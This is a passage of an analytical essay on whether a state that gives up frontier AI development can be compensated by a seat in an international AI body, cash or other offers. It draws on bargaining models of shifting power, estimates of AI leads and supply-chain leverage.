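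*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) finds the same logic beyond wars between states, in models of coups, civil wars and political parties that limit their successors' choices. In James Fearon's civil war model, a temporarily weak government offers rebels control over their region. The rebels expect the government to take that control back once it recovers, so they reject the offer and fight while it is still weak. The offer is close to that of a seat in an international institution, because both promise a lasting say in decisions.

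### A seat as a claim on the future

Powell's model can be extended to seats in international bodies, which he doesn't discuss. In this extension, state 1 is the leading AI state, state 2 is a forgoing state, and "force" includes any way of securing a share without the other state's agreement. The forgoing state could use force in this sense by refusing the deal and keeping its AI programme, and the leader could do so through sanctions, a cyberattack or ignoring a vote.

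Money paid today is part of the first term of the leader's offer, the 1. The forgoing state receives it before power shifts, though it may not be able to keep it safe afterwards. Most of a seat's value is in the second term, δ[B − M1(t+1)], because the holder expects to use the seat in later decisions. That term shrinks towards zero as M1(t+1) approaches B, regardless of the treaty's voting rules.

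Promised payments share this weakness. Suppose the leader offers 5% of its AI profits every year for thirty years, starting now. The first payment arrives immediately, but the other 29 depend on the leader's willingness to pay when it is stronger. A forgoing state that chose these payments over a vote would still rely on a promise for nearly all of its compensation.

The leader can't easily solve the problem by paying everything at once. If δ is 0.95, this year's benefit is only a twentieth of the total. In a later review, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell notes that access to capital markets or help from third parties can let a state commit more. A rich leader could borrow against its future AI income to pay much more up front.

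The model gives only an upper limit on what the forgoing state can expect. The lower limit is what that state could secure by itself, which may be almost nothing once it has no frontier AI. Where the result falls between these limits depends on how the states bargain. A seat might move the result closer to the upper limit by giving its holder a formal way to object and a place to find partners. But a seat can't push the result above that limit, much as a veto in Voeten's model can't extract more than a superpower would lose by acting alone.

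A deal can also go ahead when the seat is worth very little. A small state with no prospect of building frontier AI has an M2(t) close to zero, so it may accept almost any offer. China could gain a lot by continuing its own programme, so its M2(t) is large and a weak promise won't satisfy it.

### How large a shift is too large?

Suppose that using force destroys a fraction d of the flow and the winner takes everything that is left. If state 1 would win with probability p, it can secure p(1−d)B, and state 2 can secure (1−p)(1−d)B. The surplus from peace is dB, the part that fighting would have destroyed. Now let state 1's chance of winning rise by Δ next year. With δ close to 1, the breakdown condition becomes

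Δ(1−d) > d, or Δ > d/(1−d).

If force would destroy 20% of the benefits (d = 0.2), a deal must fail once the leader's chance of winning rises by more than 25 percentage points, for example from 50% to 80%. States that care less about the future can tolerate a slightly larger rise, up to about 29 points if δ is 0.95 and the starting chance is 50%. If force would destroy half of the benefits or more, no rise is large enough to make a deal impossible. If it would destroy only 2%, a rise of just over two points is enough.

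Under the same assumptions, the leader can credibly leave the weaker state at most a 1 − p(1−d) share of future benefits.

| Leader's chance of winning | Force destroys 50% | Force destroys 20% | Force destroys 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 60% | 51% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 40% | 26.5% |
| 90% | 55% | 28% | 11.8% |
| 100% | 50% | 20% | 2% |

Even a leader that is certain to win can credibly leave the weaker state 20% of the flow if force would destroy 20%, because fighting would gain it only the other 80%. If force would destroy only 2%, that share falls to 2%. Making force less destructive therefore matters as much as improving the leader's odds of winning, and once the leader is sure to win, only the first can still reduce the weaker state's share.

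The United States could already defeat most other countries in a war. Those countries keep what they have partly because the destruction and losses from conquering them would outweigh the gains. An AI lead that let a state disable an opponent's weapons without damaging its factories would weaken that protection, even if it didn't change who would win. How far AI could make this possible is a separate and difficult question.

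Ignoring a vote against releasing a model would require no coercion, so d could be very small for such a decision long before anyone had a decisive advantage.

In these terms, institutionalists and realists disagree about the size of d, which includes lost trade and goodwill as well as physical damage. If an AI body became so useful that breaking with it raised d from 0.02 to 0.1, the ceiling would rise from 2% to 10%, even against a leader that was sure to win. That would be a real benefit of membership, though the share would still be small.

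In his later review, Powell questions the condition because it seems to require a very large shift in power. States can usually offset part of a shift by spending more on arms. A forgoing state is less able to do this because it has promised not to respond in the field where the leader is pulling ahead.

The shift does not have to happen in one year. Krainin (2015) found that relatively slow but persistent shifts in power can cause a preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. To extend the arithmetic above, let δ be 0.99, so that the whole flow is worth 100, and let d be 0.2. Suppose the leader's chance of winning rises by four points a year, from 50% to 90% over a decade. In the first year its power grows by only about 3 units, far less than the surplus of 20. Over ten years it grows by about 25 units after discounting, which is more than the surplus, so a state that looks that far ahead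 has reason to act now.

A lead that grows only a little each year should therefore not reassure a forgoing state. The fact that a bargain has survived its first five years is also little evidence that it will survive the next five.

These calculations assume that both sides can foresee the shift in power, but with AI they can't. A state may underestimate the leader's future power and sign a deal it should have refused, or overestimate it and turn down a deal that would have held.

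### Giving up the source of bargaining power

In the examples so far, power shifts regardless of what the states agree to. But a state that signs an agreement to forgo frontier AI causes part of the shift itself. Fearon studied this kind of bargain in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), using territory as his main example. In his model, one state demands some division of the territory each year, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The land each state holds this year determines its chance of winning a war next year.

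Fearon found that the second state usually gives way rather than fight at the first demand, even though each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. As long as a small change in territory makes only a small difference to the odds of winning a war, the first state can find a demand that isn't worth fighting over. It can then make another the following year.

Suppose in Fearon's model that a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, that the second state's losses from fighting would equal twice the territory's annual value, and that the discount factor δ is 0.9. The second state then gives up 2% of the territory each year. If it starts with half, it loses everything in 25 years without a war. If territory did not affect power, the first state would take 20% at once and then stop. Because concessions weaken the second state, it resists harder and gives up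 less at a time, but the losses continue.

Whether the concessions ever stop depends on how much the extra territory adds to military strength. If it adds little, which Fearon calls "defense dominance", the state that gives ground barely weakens and becomes less willing to give up more. The two states then settle on a stable division. Under "offense dominance", a little more territory makes a large difference, and the state that starts ahead eventually eliminates the other or comes close to it.

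War becomes possible when a small concession, such as a river crossing or a mountain pass, gives the other side a sudden jump in power. In Fearon's version, even a small jump can be enough if the states are patient. Powell showed that if war destroys a fraction d of all future benefits, the jump has to be at least d/(1−d) for war to be possible, or 0.25 in the earlier example.

Forgoing frontier AI is a concession of the kind Fearon describes. His model suggests that making the concession in small, reversible steps, one of the usual safeguards, may not protect the state. It might accept a cap on training computation, then agree to close its largest data centres, and later let its research teams disperse. No single step would justify breaking the agreement, but together they could leave the state with nothing to bargain with.

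The result would depend on how much power a state gains from slightly better AI. If better systems help their owner build better ones, the lead may compound, which would resemble offence dominance. If somewhat older systems can do most of what matters for defence, a state that stops improving its AI could remain fairly secure. A single decisive capability would resemble the mountain pass, and a state that expected it might refuse to concede anything.

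The leader could also gradually strip a seat of its influence through budget cuts and rule changes, each too minor to make the other members walk out. Fearon mentions a similar case, in which parties negotiate over electoral rules that will affect their strength in later negotiations.

The order in which states stop matters too. Powell shows that a state which bargains when it could have attacked gives its opponent the chance to strike first. If force destroys 20% of the benefits, peace between patient states becomes impossible when striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than 12.5 percentage points and being attacked first lowers it by the same amount. An AI agreement that required one side to shut down its systems before the other would create a similar danger.

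### Can states bargain over the lead itself?

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state that frightens others doesn't give up some of its strength. In his model, states negotiate over both benefits and the resources that decide who would win a war. The rising state can surrender enough of those resources now that it can't exploit the other side later. He proves that war then never occurs, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been.

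States have sometimes made such bargains. After the First World War the United States was on course to overtake the British navy, but it accepted limits on its fleet under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which involved scrapping 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, created by a 1951 treaty, placed French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, which could monitor the industries and impose fines. The Authority could not physically enforce its decisions, but Chadefaux argues that a sustained violation would have warned the other members of hostile intentions.

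If he is right, a forgoing state should pay close attention to what its seat lets it decide. A vote on the limit for training computation could slow the growth of the leader's power, provided the leader complies while others can still respond, but a vote on how to share AI profits would not. A leader that gives up chips now is less able to break the deal later. A promise to accept a lower limit in five years has the same weakness as any other promise about the future.

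Chadefaux also explains why such bargains can fail. States can't hand back knowledge. If a government closed a data centre, its researchers would still know how to train the next model. He thinks this problem is less serious than it looks because knowledge usually needs material resources to be useful. For AI, that would be a reason to focus on chips and electricity. Bargains can also fail when a capability can't be divided, such as a state's first nuclear weapon, or when a rising state cares less about the future than its partner does and so refuses to give up enough now.

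Third parties are probably the greatest obstacle to a leading AI state making its promise credible by limiting its own power, because a state that weakens itself to reassure one country also becomes weaker against others. If the United States slowed its AI programme to reassure Brazil, it would also lose ground to China. Both leading AI states would probably have to accept limits together, and a forgoing state's seat gives it little influence over whether they do.

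Domestic politics can undo a bargain too. In 1930 an assassin shot the Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, after he had signed another naval agreement, which many in the army and on the right considered treason. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Chadefaux's main model covers only two periods, so it leaves out the later years in which a state can rebuild what it gave up.

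### Why elites once bought peace with votes

Ruling elites have sometimes prevented revolutions by extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that they did so because a promise to keep redistributing money would have been less credible. A frightened elite could tax itself and give the money to the poor, but the poor knew it could stop once the danger had passed. Giving the poor the vote changed who would set taxes in later years, so they no longer had to trust the elite to keep paying.

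In the economists' model, the poor can threaten revolution only in some years. If these years are rare, temporary payments won't satisfy the poor, and the elite extends the vote. If they are common, the elite can keep power and pay whenever the threat returns. Acemoglu and Robinson think this could explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state instead of extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the paper. According to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), the correction concerned the proposition that sets out these conditions, so the general argument is more reliable than the exact cut-off.

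Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% by 1927. Inequality in England and Wales, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901. The timing fits the theory, although the First World War must account for some of the rise in taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably also contributed to the reforms.

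This is the best theoretical argument for taking a seat rather than a schedule of future payments. A forgoing state that is about to lose its leverage is in much the same position as the poor in a revolutionary year. If it gets a lasting say in decisions, it won't have to rely on the leader's generosity later.

The argument assumes, however, that nobody can take the vote away once the elite has granted it. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this by arguing that people are hard to exclude once they have formed political parties, but they acknowledge that coups happen. In Powell's summary of their later work on political transitions, the rich may overthrow a democracy during an economic crisis because they expect the poor to raise taxes again once the crisis ends. A country can then alternate between democracy and rule by the elite.

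The number of votes also matters. In the franchise model, extending the vote to some of the poor has no value as a commitment unless they become the majority. A single forgoing state would be like a poor minority with the vote if the leader and its allies held most of the votes in the institution. A veto would give it more influence, but only to block decisions, whereas the British poor gained the power to set taxes.

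### Formal power without an enforcer

Economists distinguish de jure power, which comes from rules such as those that grant votes and vetoes, from de facto power, which comes from force, wealth, organisation or technology. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, show that an elite that loses de jure power has a reason to invest in de facto power, which can partly or even fully offset the loss. One possible result is a "captured democracy", in which the democratic system survives but economic institutions still favour the elite.

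The American South is one of Acemoglu and Robinson's examples. Black men gained the vote after the Civil War, and a constitutional amendment protected it from 1870. In 1877, the federal government stopped using troops to support the new state governments. White elites regained control through violence and fraud, and later through poll taxes and literacy tests. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900, even though the amendment was still in force.

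The right to vote regained much of its value after the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which let the federal government register voters and block discriminatory election rules. An authority stronger than the local elite was now willing to enforce a right that had existed on paper for almost a century. Without that enforcement, formal power had been worth little, even in a country with courts and a constitution. No authority has the power over the leading AI states that the federal government had over Louisiana.

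Domestic institutions also give voters control over the means to carry out their decisions. The British electorate chose a Parliament that controlled the tax collectors and the army's budget. A majority in an international AI body would not control the leader's data centres, police or courts. Similarly, Powell points out that a party that gains a few seats in a legislature can become much more powerful, but only because a strong institution gives a majority its privileges and other people respect those privileges.

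That is also why we can learn little about treaties from the best statistical evidence for Powell's mechanism. It comes from American state politics, where parties try to bind their successors. Democrats were more likely to pass laws that force agencies to follow set procedures when they expected to lose power soon. Such laws can stay in force after the party that passed them loses power, because courts make the next government obey them. Powell warns that the evidence has limited relevance where institutions are weak.

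*War as a Commitment Problem* compares agreements between states to arbitration between two firms. Arbitration can save both firms money, but only if the loser can't ignore the ruling, and a leading AI state could ignore a ruling against it.

The two bargains also differ in what the weaker side keeps. British workers who gained the vote in 1867 were still numerous and could still strike, so the elite had some reason to fear them if it went back on the reform. A forgoing state gives up its frontier AI programme in exchange for its seat, and that programme may have been the main reason the leader was willing to bargain.

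## How far could a lead in AI free a state from needing others?

A forgoing state's seat loses value only to the extent that the leader stops needing other states, and AI could reduce that need in three ways. Military superiority would let a leader take what it now has to buy. Much faster economic growth than elsewhere would make the rest of the world too small to matter as a customer or partner. A leader that made all its own chips, machines and power would not need foreign suppliers. A state could go far in one of these ways without making any progress in the others.

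### How large is the lead now?

Among models that anyone can buy or download, the lead is a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best proprietary models with open-weight ones, whose developers publish the weights. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Its October report on cybersecurity, which has military uses, put the gap there at six to seven months.

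These figures may make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, where developers can't see the test data.

Open-weight models limit how far a state that forgoes frontier AI can fall behind, because it can download a model that nobody else can switch off. But the state needs chips to run the model, and it depends on companies continuing to publish new ones. An agreement that restricted frontier AI might well restrict publication too.

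The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If leading models gain 10 points a month on some scale, a follower three months behind trails by 30 points. If everyone's progress then doubles in speed and the follower stays three months behind, the gap grows to 60 points.

Public comparisons also leave out models that laboratories have built but not released. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The best outside evidence on unreleased models comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It examined Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 and saw performance data on both released and unreleased models.

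METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons why this last figure is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models are.

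A foreign government can't check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. That is reasonable for a company, but foreign delegates would face the same redactions. Even people with access can disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

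### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

The hardest test of military independence is a state with nuclear weapons, which can retaliate even while it is losing.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, review the worry that AI could remove this protection. AI might locate an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that the leading state could destroy them, or help build an impenetrable missile defence. A state with such a decisive advantage could turn the international system from "anarchy to hierarchy". That would end the anarchy that Mearsheimer's realism assumes, in which no authority stands above states.

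Other analysts doubt it. James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such methods and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome them. A first strike also has to be almost perfect, since one surviving submarine can carry enough warheads to devastate a country. An AI system that found 90% of an opponent's launchers would still leave its owner exposed to retaliation. Military independence from a nuclear power would therefore probably come late and suddenly, if at all.

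Spying may also make a lead short-lived. An essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that AI companies are far from being able to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their systems. By default, other states would stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by how much computing power they had. This is some comfort to China, but much less to a forgoing state with a small intelligence service and few data centres.

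### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In a tentative essay for Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone. He sets aside the possibility that other states would use force to stop it.

Economies have usually grown roughly exponentially. If two countries both grow at 3% a year, the one that starts eight times larger stays eight times larger. Davidson argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work, could change this. A country could spend its output on making more AI and robot workers, who would produce more output to spend on still more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger, so the larger economy would also grow faster. He acknowledges that most economists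 don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

His charts use the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Under this equation a country's growth rate at any moment is k times its output. In an invented example, the leader starts with 60 units of output and grows at 3% a year, while everyone else together starts with 40 and grows at 2%.

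| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |
| 33.2 | 15,000 | 119 | 99.2% |

Most of the change comes at the end. For twenty years the leader's share rises by less than half a percentage point a year, too slowly to cause alarm. The equation gives infinite output soon after year 33, so real limits would have to slow growth before then.

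The leader in this example starts with more than half of world output. It needs that much because the other countries grow like a single economy if they trade freely with one another, and the larger bloc wins. The United States produces about a quarter of world output today, and Davidson thinks AGI could plausibly take it past half. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a comparable gain would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

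Davidson doesn't think the leading state's need for trade would protect other countries. No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would hurt the leader too. But if this cut every country's output to a third, a leader that began with more than half of total output would still have more than half. The leader could also cut off trade gradually, or threaten to do so and demand trade terms that preserved its lead.

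He finds copying a much stronger objection. The leader has to discover each technology, while followers can buy it, take it apart, hire people who know it or steal it. American companies would also want to sell AI services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. In his example, American AI systems show German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, so Germany ends up with the robots. To prevent this, Washington would have to block sales that made its own companies richer.

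Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks a US-led bloc might try this against authoritarian states by extending today's controls on AI chips. He thinks a small group might also try it after seizing power in a coup, and could use obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy.

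Davidson says that a leading country is more likely to pass half of world output if it keeps others from developing AI close to the frontier. An agreement by another state to forgo frontier AI could partly achieve this, which would help remove the obstacle he considers most serious. How much it helped would depend on what that state could still do. Technology would keep spreading if its firms could use the best models and build whatever those models designed, but much less would spread if it received only older models through the leader's servers.

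Belonging to the winning bloc is less safe than it seems. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom join together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology might prevent the second split, but a small ally would be relying on its partners to keep sharing it.

Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that was ahead when it became possible to collect the rest might claim most of it. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources.

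### When does an early lead last?

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has a more detailed model of the same problem. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, studies a leading bloc and a following one and asks when a head start fades and when it feeds on itself. He tracks three gaps between them: x in the quality of their AI, z in how widely they use it, and h in the hardware they have to run it. Once the head start is over, the gaps change as follows:

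dx/dt = λₓx + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = λ_z z + ρx − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = λₕh + μy

Here y is the resulting gap in income. The *min* in the first equation means that a bloc learns only from AI it has the hardware to run. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that nobody loses control of it.

| Parameter | What it measures | Range tried |
|---|---|---|
| λₓ | Whether a gap in AI quality shrinks through copying (negative) or widens by itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
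| λ_z | How fast the follower catches up in using AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λₕ | How fast it catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI improves it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much a lead in income speeds up hardware investment | 0.003 to 0.1 |

When hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, a lead fades if copying outpaces the loop in which use improves AI and better AI increases use. This means that λₓ + λ_z must be negative and λₓλ_z must be greater than βρ. If λₓ and λ_z are both −0.2, each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years, and λₓλ_z is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.9, βρ is 0.81 and the lead grows, even though AI isn't speeding up its own improvement. A leader can also pull ahead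 by spending its extra income on hardware, which lets it use and improve its AI more.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with random values from these ranges. The next table shows the outcomes after twenty years. Each range in the table covers both fast and slow investment.

| Length of head start | Runs in which the lead fades | Runs in which the leader becomes 100 times richer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
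| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

In the remaining runs, the lead grows slowly, and after twenty years the leader is on average about 30% richer. A longer head start makes an extreme outcome more likely but hardly changes how often the lead fades.

These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λₓ, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities, and he warns against treating them as forecasts. He drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs began with a gap in AI quality that widens by itself. Those runs make up 96% of the ones that reached a hundredfold gap. Anyone who thinks copying usually narrows the gap would choose a different range and get far fewer extreme outcomes. Sytsma also notes that if followers caught up faster as they fell further behind, the gap would grow very large but stay finite instead of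 widening forever.

A lot therefore depends on λₓ, and METR's evidence bears on it. Sytsma gets his upper limit for λₓ by assuming that AI quadruples the speed of software progress, that half of this progress matters for overall quality, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain after others have copied it. If AI only doubles the speed, the same formula gives a λₓ of about 0.18, and a gap would double by itself in roughly four years. But the formula assumes that only the leader has such AI, which doesn't yet match the public record. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its developer published the weights, and Raschka finds that its successor was only 64 days behind at the same point.

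Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. What he calls full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows the growth of its infrastructure. A medium-strength version prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI research, but in only 6% of the cases with it. Acting early generally helped more than acting forcefully later. If a forgoing state waits for proof of the leader's dominance before using its vote or its exports as leverage, neither may have much effect.

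### What does a leader still have to buy?

*Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure* proposes judging a supplier's leverage by how long the buyer would need to build an alternative. A buyer that needs only months can live off its stocks in the meantime, but the supplier can demand a great deal from one that needs ten years.

**Chipmaking equipment** probably gives the longest-lasting leverage. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The Atlantic Council quotes an older estimate by ASML's then chief executive that China would need up to fifteen years to become self-sufficient in semiconductors. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) expects superpowers to build domestic supply chains in only "a handful of years". The difference may depend on how much AI speeds up engineering, which nobody has yet been able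 to observe. Dutch leverage over Washington is also weaker than the monopoly suggests, because ASML depends on American components.

An embargo on chipmaking machines would work slowly. A leader could keep making chips with the machines it already owns for as long as it could maintain them, and its existing data centres would keep running. It would struggle to expand, but could still release a model the week after the embargo began.

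Chip fabrication is easier to move. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors, and South Korea makes much of the specialised memory. The United States has been subsidising domestic plants since 2022, and Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip plant. Taiwan's leverage over Washington could shrink considerably in that time, although a new plant also needs experienced staff and hundreds of suppliers.

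**Energy** comes from many places, so any one supplier is easier to replace. But data centres take between 1.25 and 5.5 years to build, so a country that can provide electricity and land sooner has bargaining power. According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates used its capital, energy and geopolitical position to obtain access to advanced American models. It did so while American companies were short of capacity. Once they have enough elsewhere, a country in the same position could probably not ask for as much.

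**Markets** give leverage in proportion to their size. The United States produces a quarter of world output, so foreign economies are together three times the size of its own. If its share rose to 70%, they would be less than half its size, and at 99% about a hundredth. This leverage could last for decades if AI spreads widely, but it would almost disappear if Davidson's scenario came true. Few forgoing states have a market large enough to give them leverage on their own.

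Talent is the weakest source of leverage, although leading laboratories employ many foreign researchers. To use them as leverage, a government would have to stop its citizens from emigrating or call them home. If METR is right that AI already accounts for most of the recent acceleration, laboratories may also need fewer new researchers, and this leverage could fade within a few years.

AI could increase some of the leading states' needs for others before it reduces them. As AI makes thinking abundant, the things that thinking can't replace become more valuable, and many of them are outside the leading AI states. For this reason, Forethought advises middle powers to build factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, and those with nuclear weapons to keep the ability to strike back. A country with good factories might therefore have more bargaining power in the first years of advanced AI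 than it has now.

That period may be short. In Sytsma's runs with self-reinforcing AI research, the leader took about ten years on average to become a hundred times richer. Building a new chip plant takes less time than that. A supplier that wants something lasting in return would have to get it while the leader still has no alternative. Plans to turn supplies into guarantees are meant to achieve this. States that supply nothing critical would have to rely on the few that do.

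### A large lead and a decisive one

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power sides with one superpower and hopes that it wins the race to superintelligence. For the wager to succeed, the superpower would have to get there first, keep control of its AI and avoid a war with its rivals. Even then, the ally would have "absolutely no recourse" if the winner chose to violate its sovereignty. A forgoing state with a seat in the winner's institution would be in much the same position.

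This conclusion depends on AI taking over the main bottlenecks in AI research. Progress in every strategic field would then depend only on how good a state's best AI was at improving AI. The leader would improve fastest and could turn its lead into overwhelming military power. The paper also assumes that states fail to agree on limits that would prevent this. It offers no detailed forecast for the case where AI progress levels off first, though it still expects middle powers to lose diplomatic leverage as foreign companies automate their economies.

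METR found that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company, which supports the start of this argument. There is much less evidence for the later steps. Rivals may copy the results, hardware limits may slow the leader, and better AI research may not produce a way to disarm a nuclear power.

If the lead is large but falls short of this, a seat loses value gradually and unevenly. By Voeten's reasoning, if new domestic chip plants reduce what the leader would lose by bypassing an AI body, the most a member can extract with a veto falls by the same amount. The Netherlands might still get a hearing when a country without critical exports no longer does, and that country could gain by voting with the Netherlands. Members can see some of this change as new plants open and orders fall, and they have time to renegotiate.

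A leader with a decisive advantage would have almost nothing to lose by opposing any other member on any subject. Economic size might not be enough, because a state with 99% of world output could still fear a nuclear attack. Military superiority might be enough by itself, since a state that nobody could resist could take the machines and minerals it lacked. If that superiority came from an AI model the leader had never released, the other members might not learn of it until they tried to outvote the leader.

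## Does money already paid keep its value better than a seat?

A forgoing state that doubts its seat will keep its value could ask for money instead, paid in full before it stops its AI programme. The payment would then arrive before power shifts, which in Powell's model is its advantage over a seat. A leading AI state can't outvote or ignore a payment it has already made. But it may be able to freeze the money, or grow so rich that the sum hardly matters, so the payment's value depends heavily on where the money is held and what it has bought.

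Ukraine received both kinds of compensation. In 1994 it agreed to give up the nuclear warheads left on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up. In return, Russia sent fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, and the United States helped to pay. Russia, the United States and Britain also signed the Budapest Memorandum, in which they promised to respect Ukraine's borders and to consult if questions arose about those promises. The fuel arrived and produced electricity. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine asked for the consultations and Russia did not take part. The fuel had kept its value better than the right to be consulted, but it was worth very little compared with what Ukraine lost and couldn't stop an invasion.

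The table compares six things that a leading AI state could offer.

| What the forgoing state gets | Who can revoke it | When it pays | What it is worth if one state becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash spent at home | Nobody, short of using force | Mostly before the shift | Most of its everyday usefulness, but no influence |
| Reserves held abroad | The governments where the money is | Whenever the owner draws on it | Full value or nothing, as the dominant state decides |
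| Promised yearly payments | The state that pays | Over decades | Whatever the leader still chooses to pay |
| Shares in AI companies | The companies' home government, by seizure, sanctions or taxes | Through dividends or a sale, probably late | Possibly a fortune, if courts still protect foreign owners |
| Access to models | The supplier or its government, almost at once | Immediately, while access lasts | Useful, but the leader can threaten to end it |
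| A seat | The other members, by changing the rules; the leader, by ignoring or bypassing the body | At each decision | Little, apart from earlier decisions that persist |

Cash a country has already spent at home is the only item the leading AI state can't take back by giving an order to a bank, a company or its own delegates. Cancelled debt is nearly as safe, since the creditor would have to invent a new claim to collect it.

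The leader has a reason not to pay the full amount up front. A state that already has its money could restart its AI programme, and the leader would have paid for nothing. Yearly payments guard against this because the leader can stop them, but that also makes them poor protection for the recipient.

### How likely does dominance have to be?

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on the odds. Say a seat is worth 10 a year to its holder in normal times and 1 if one state becomes dominant, while money already paid is worth 6 a year either way. With p as the probability of dominance, the seat's expected value is

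10(1 − p) + p = 10 − 9p.

The money is worth more when 6 > 10 − 9p, which means when p is above 4/9, or about 44%.

A state probably needs help most under dominance, when it has the least other protection. If benefits count triple in that case, the seat is worth 10(1 − p) + 3p and the money is worth 6(1 − p) + 18p. The money is worth more once p exceeds 4/19, or about 21%.

Both thresholds assume that the money keeps its value under dominance. If its value also falls to 1, the seat is worth as much as the money under dominance and more in every other case, so the seat is never the worse choice. If the money loses only part of its value, the thresholds lie between these two results.

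| Yearly value of the money under dominance | Money wins if dominance is likelier than | The same, if benefits under dominance count triple |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44% | 21% |
| 3 | 67% | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 57% |
| 1 | Never | Never |

With a 50% chance of dominance and equal weights, money beats the seat if it keeps its full value but not if it loses half. Nobody can estimate the probability of dominance well, but a finance ministry can at least find out which governments could freeze its accounts.

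The example favors seats in one respect, because it assumes that a seat is worth more than the money in normal times. For a small state with one vote among 193, a seat might be worth less than 5. Even at 5, the money would be better whatever the odds, provided it kept its value.

A forgoing state may also learn about a leader's intentions by asking for cash. A leader that expects to become dominant has a reason to offer seats instead, because it won't have to honour them, whereas cash comes out of this year's budget. But a refusal to pay cash doesn't prove bad intentions, since legislatures dislike large payments to foreign governments for many other reasons.

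### Russia's frozen reserves

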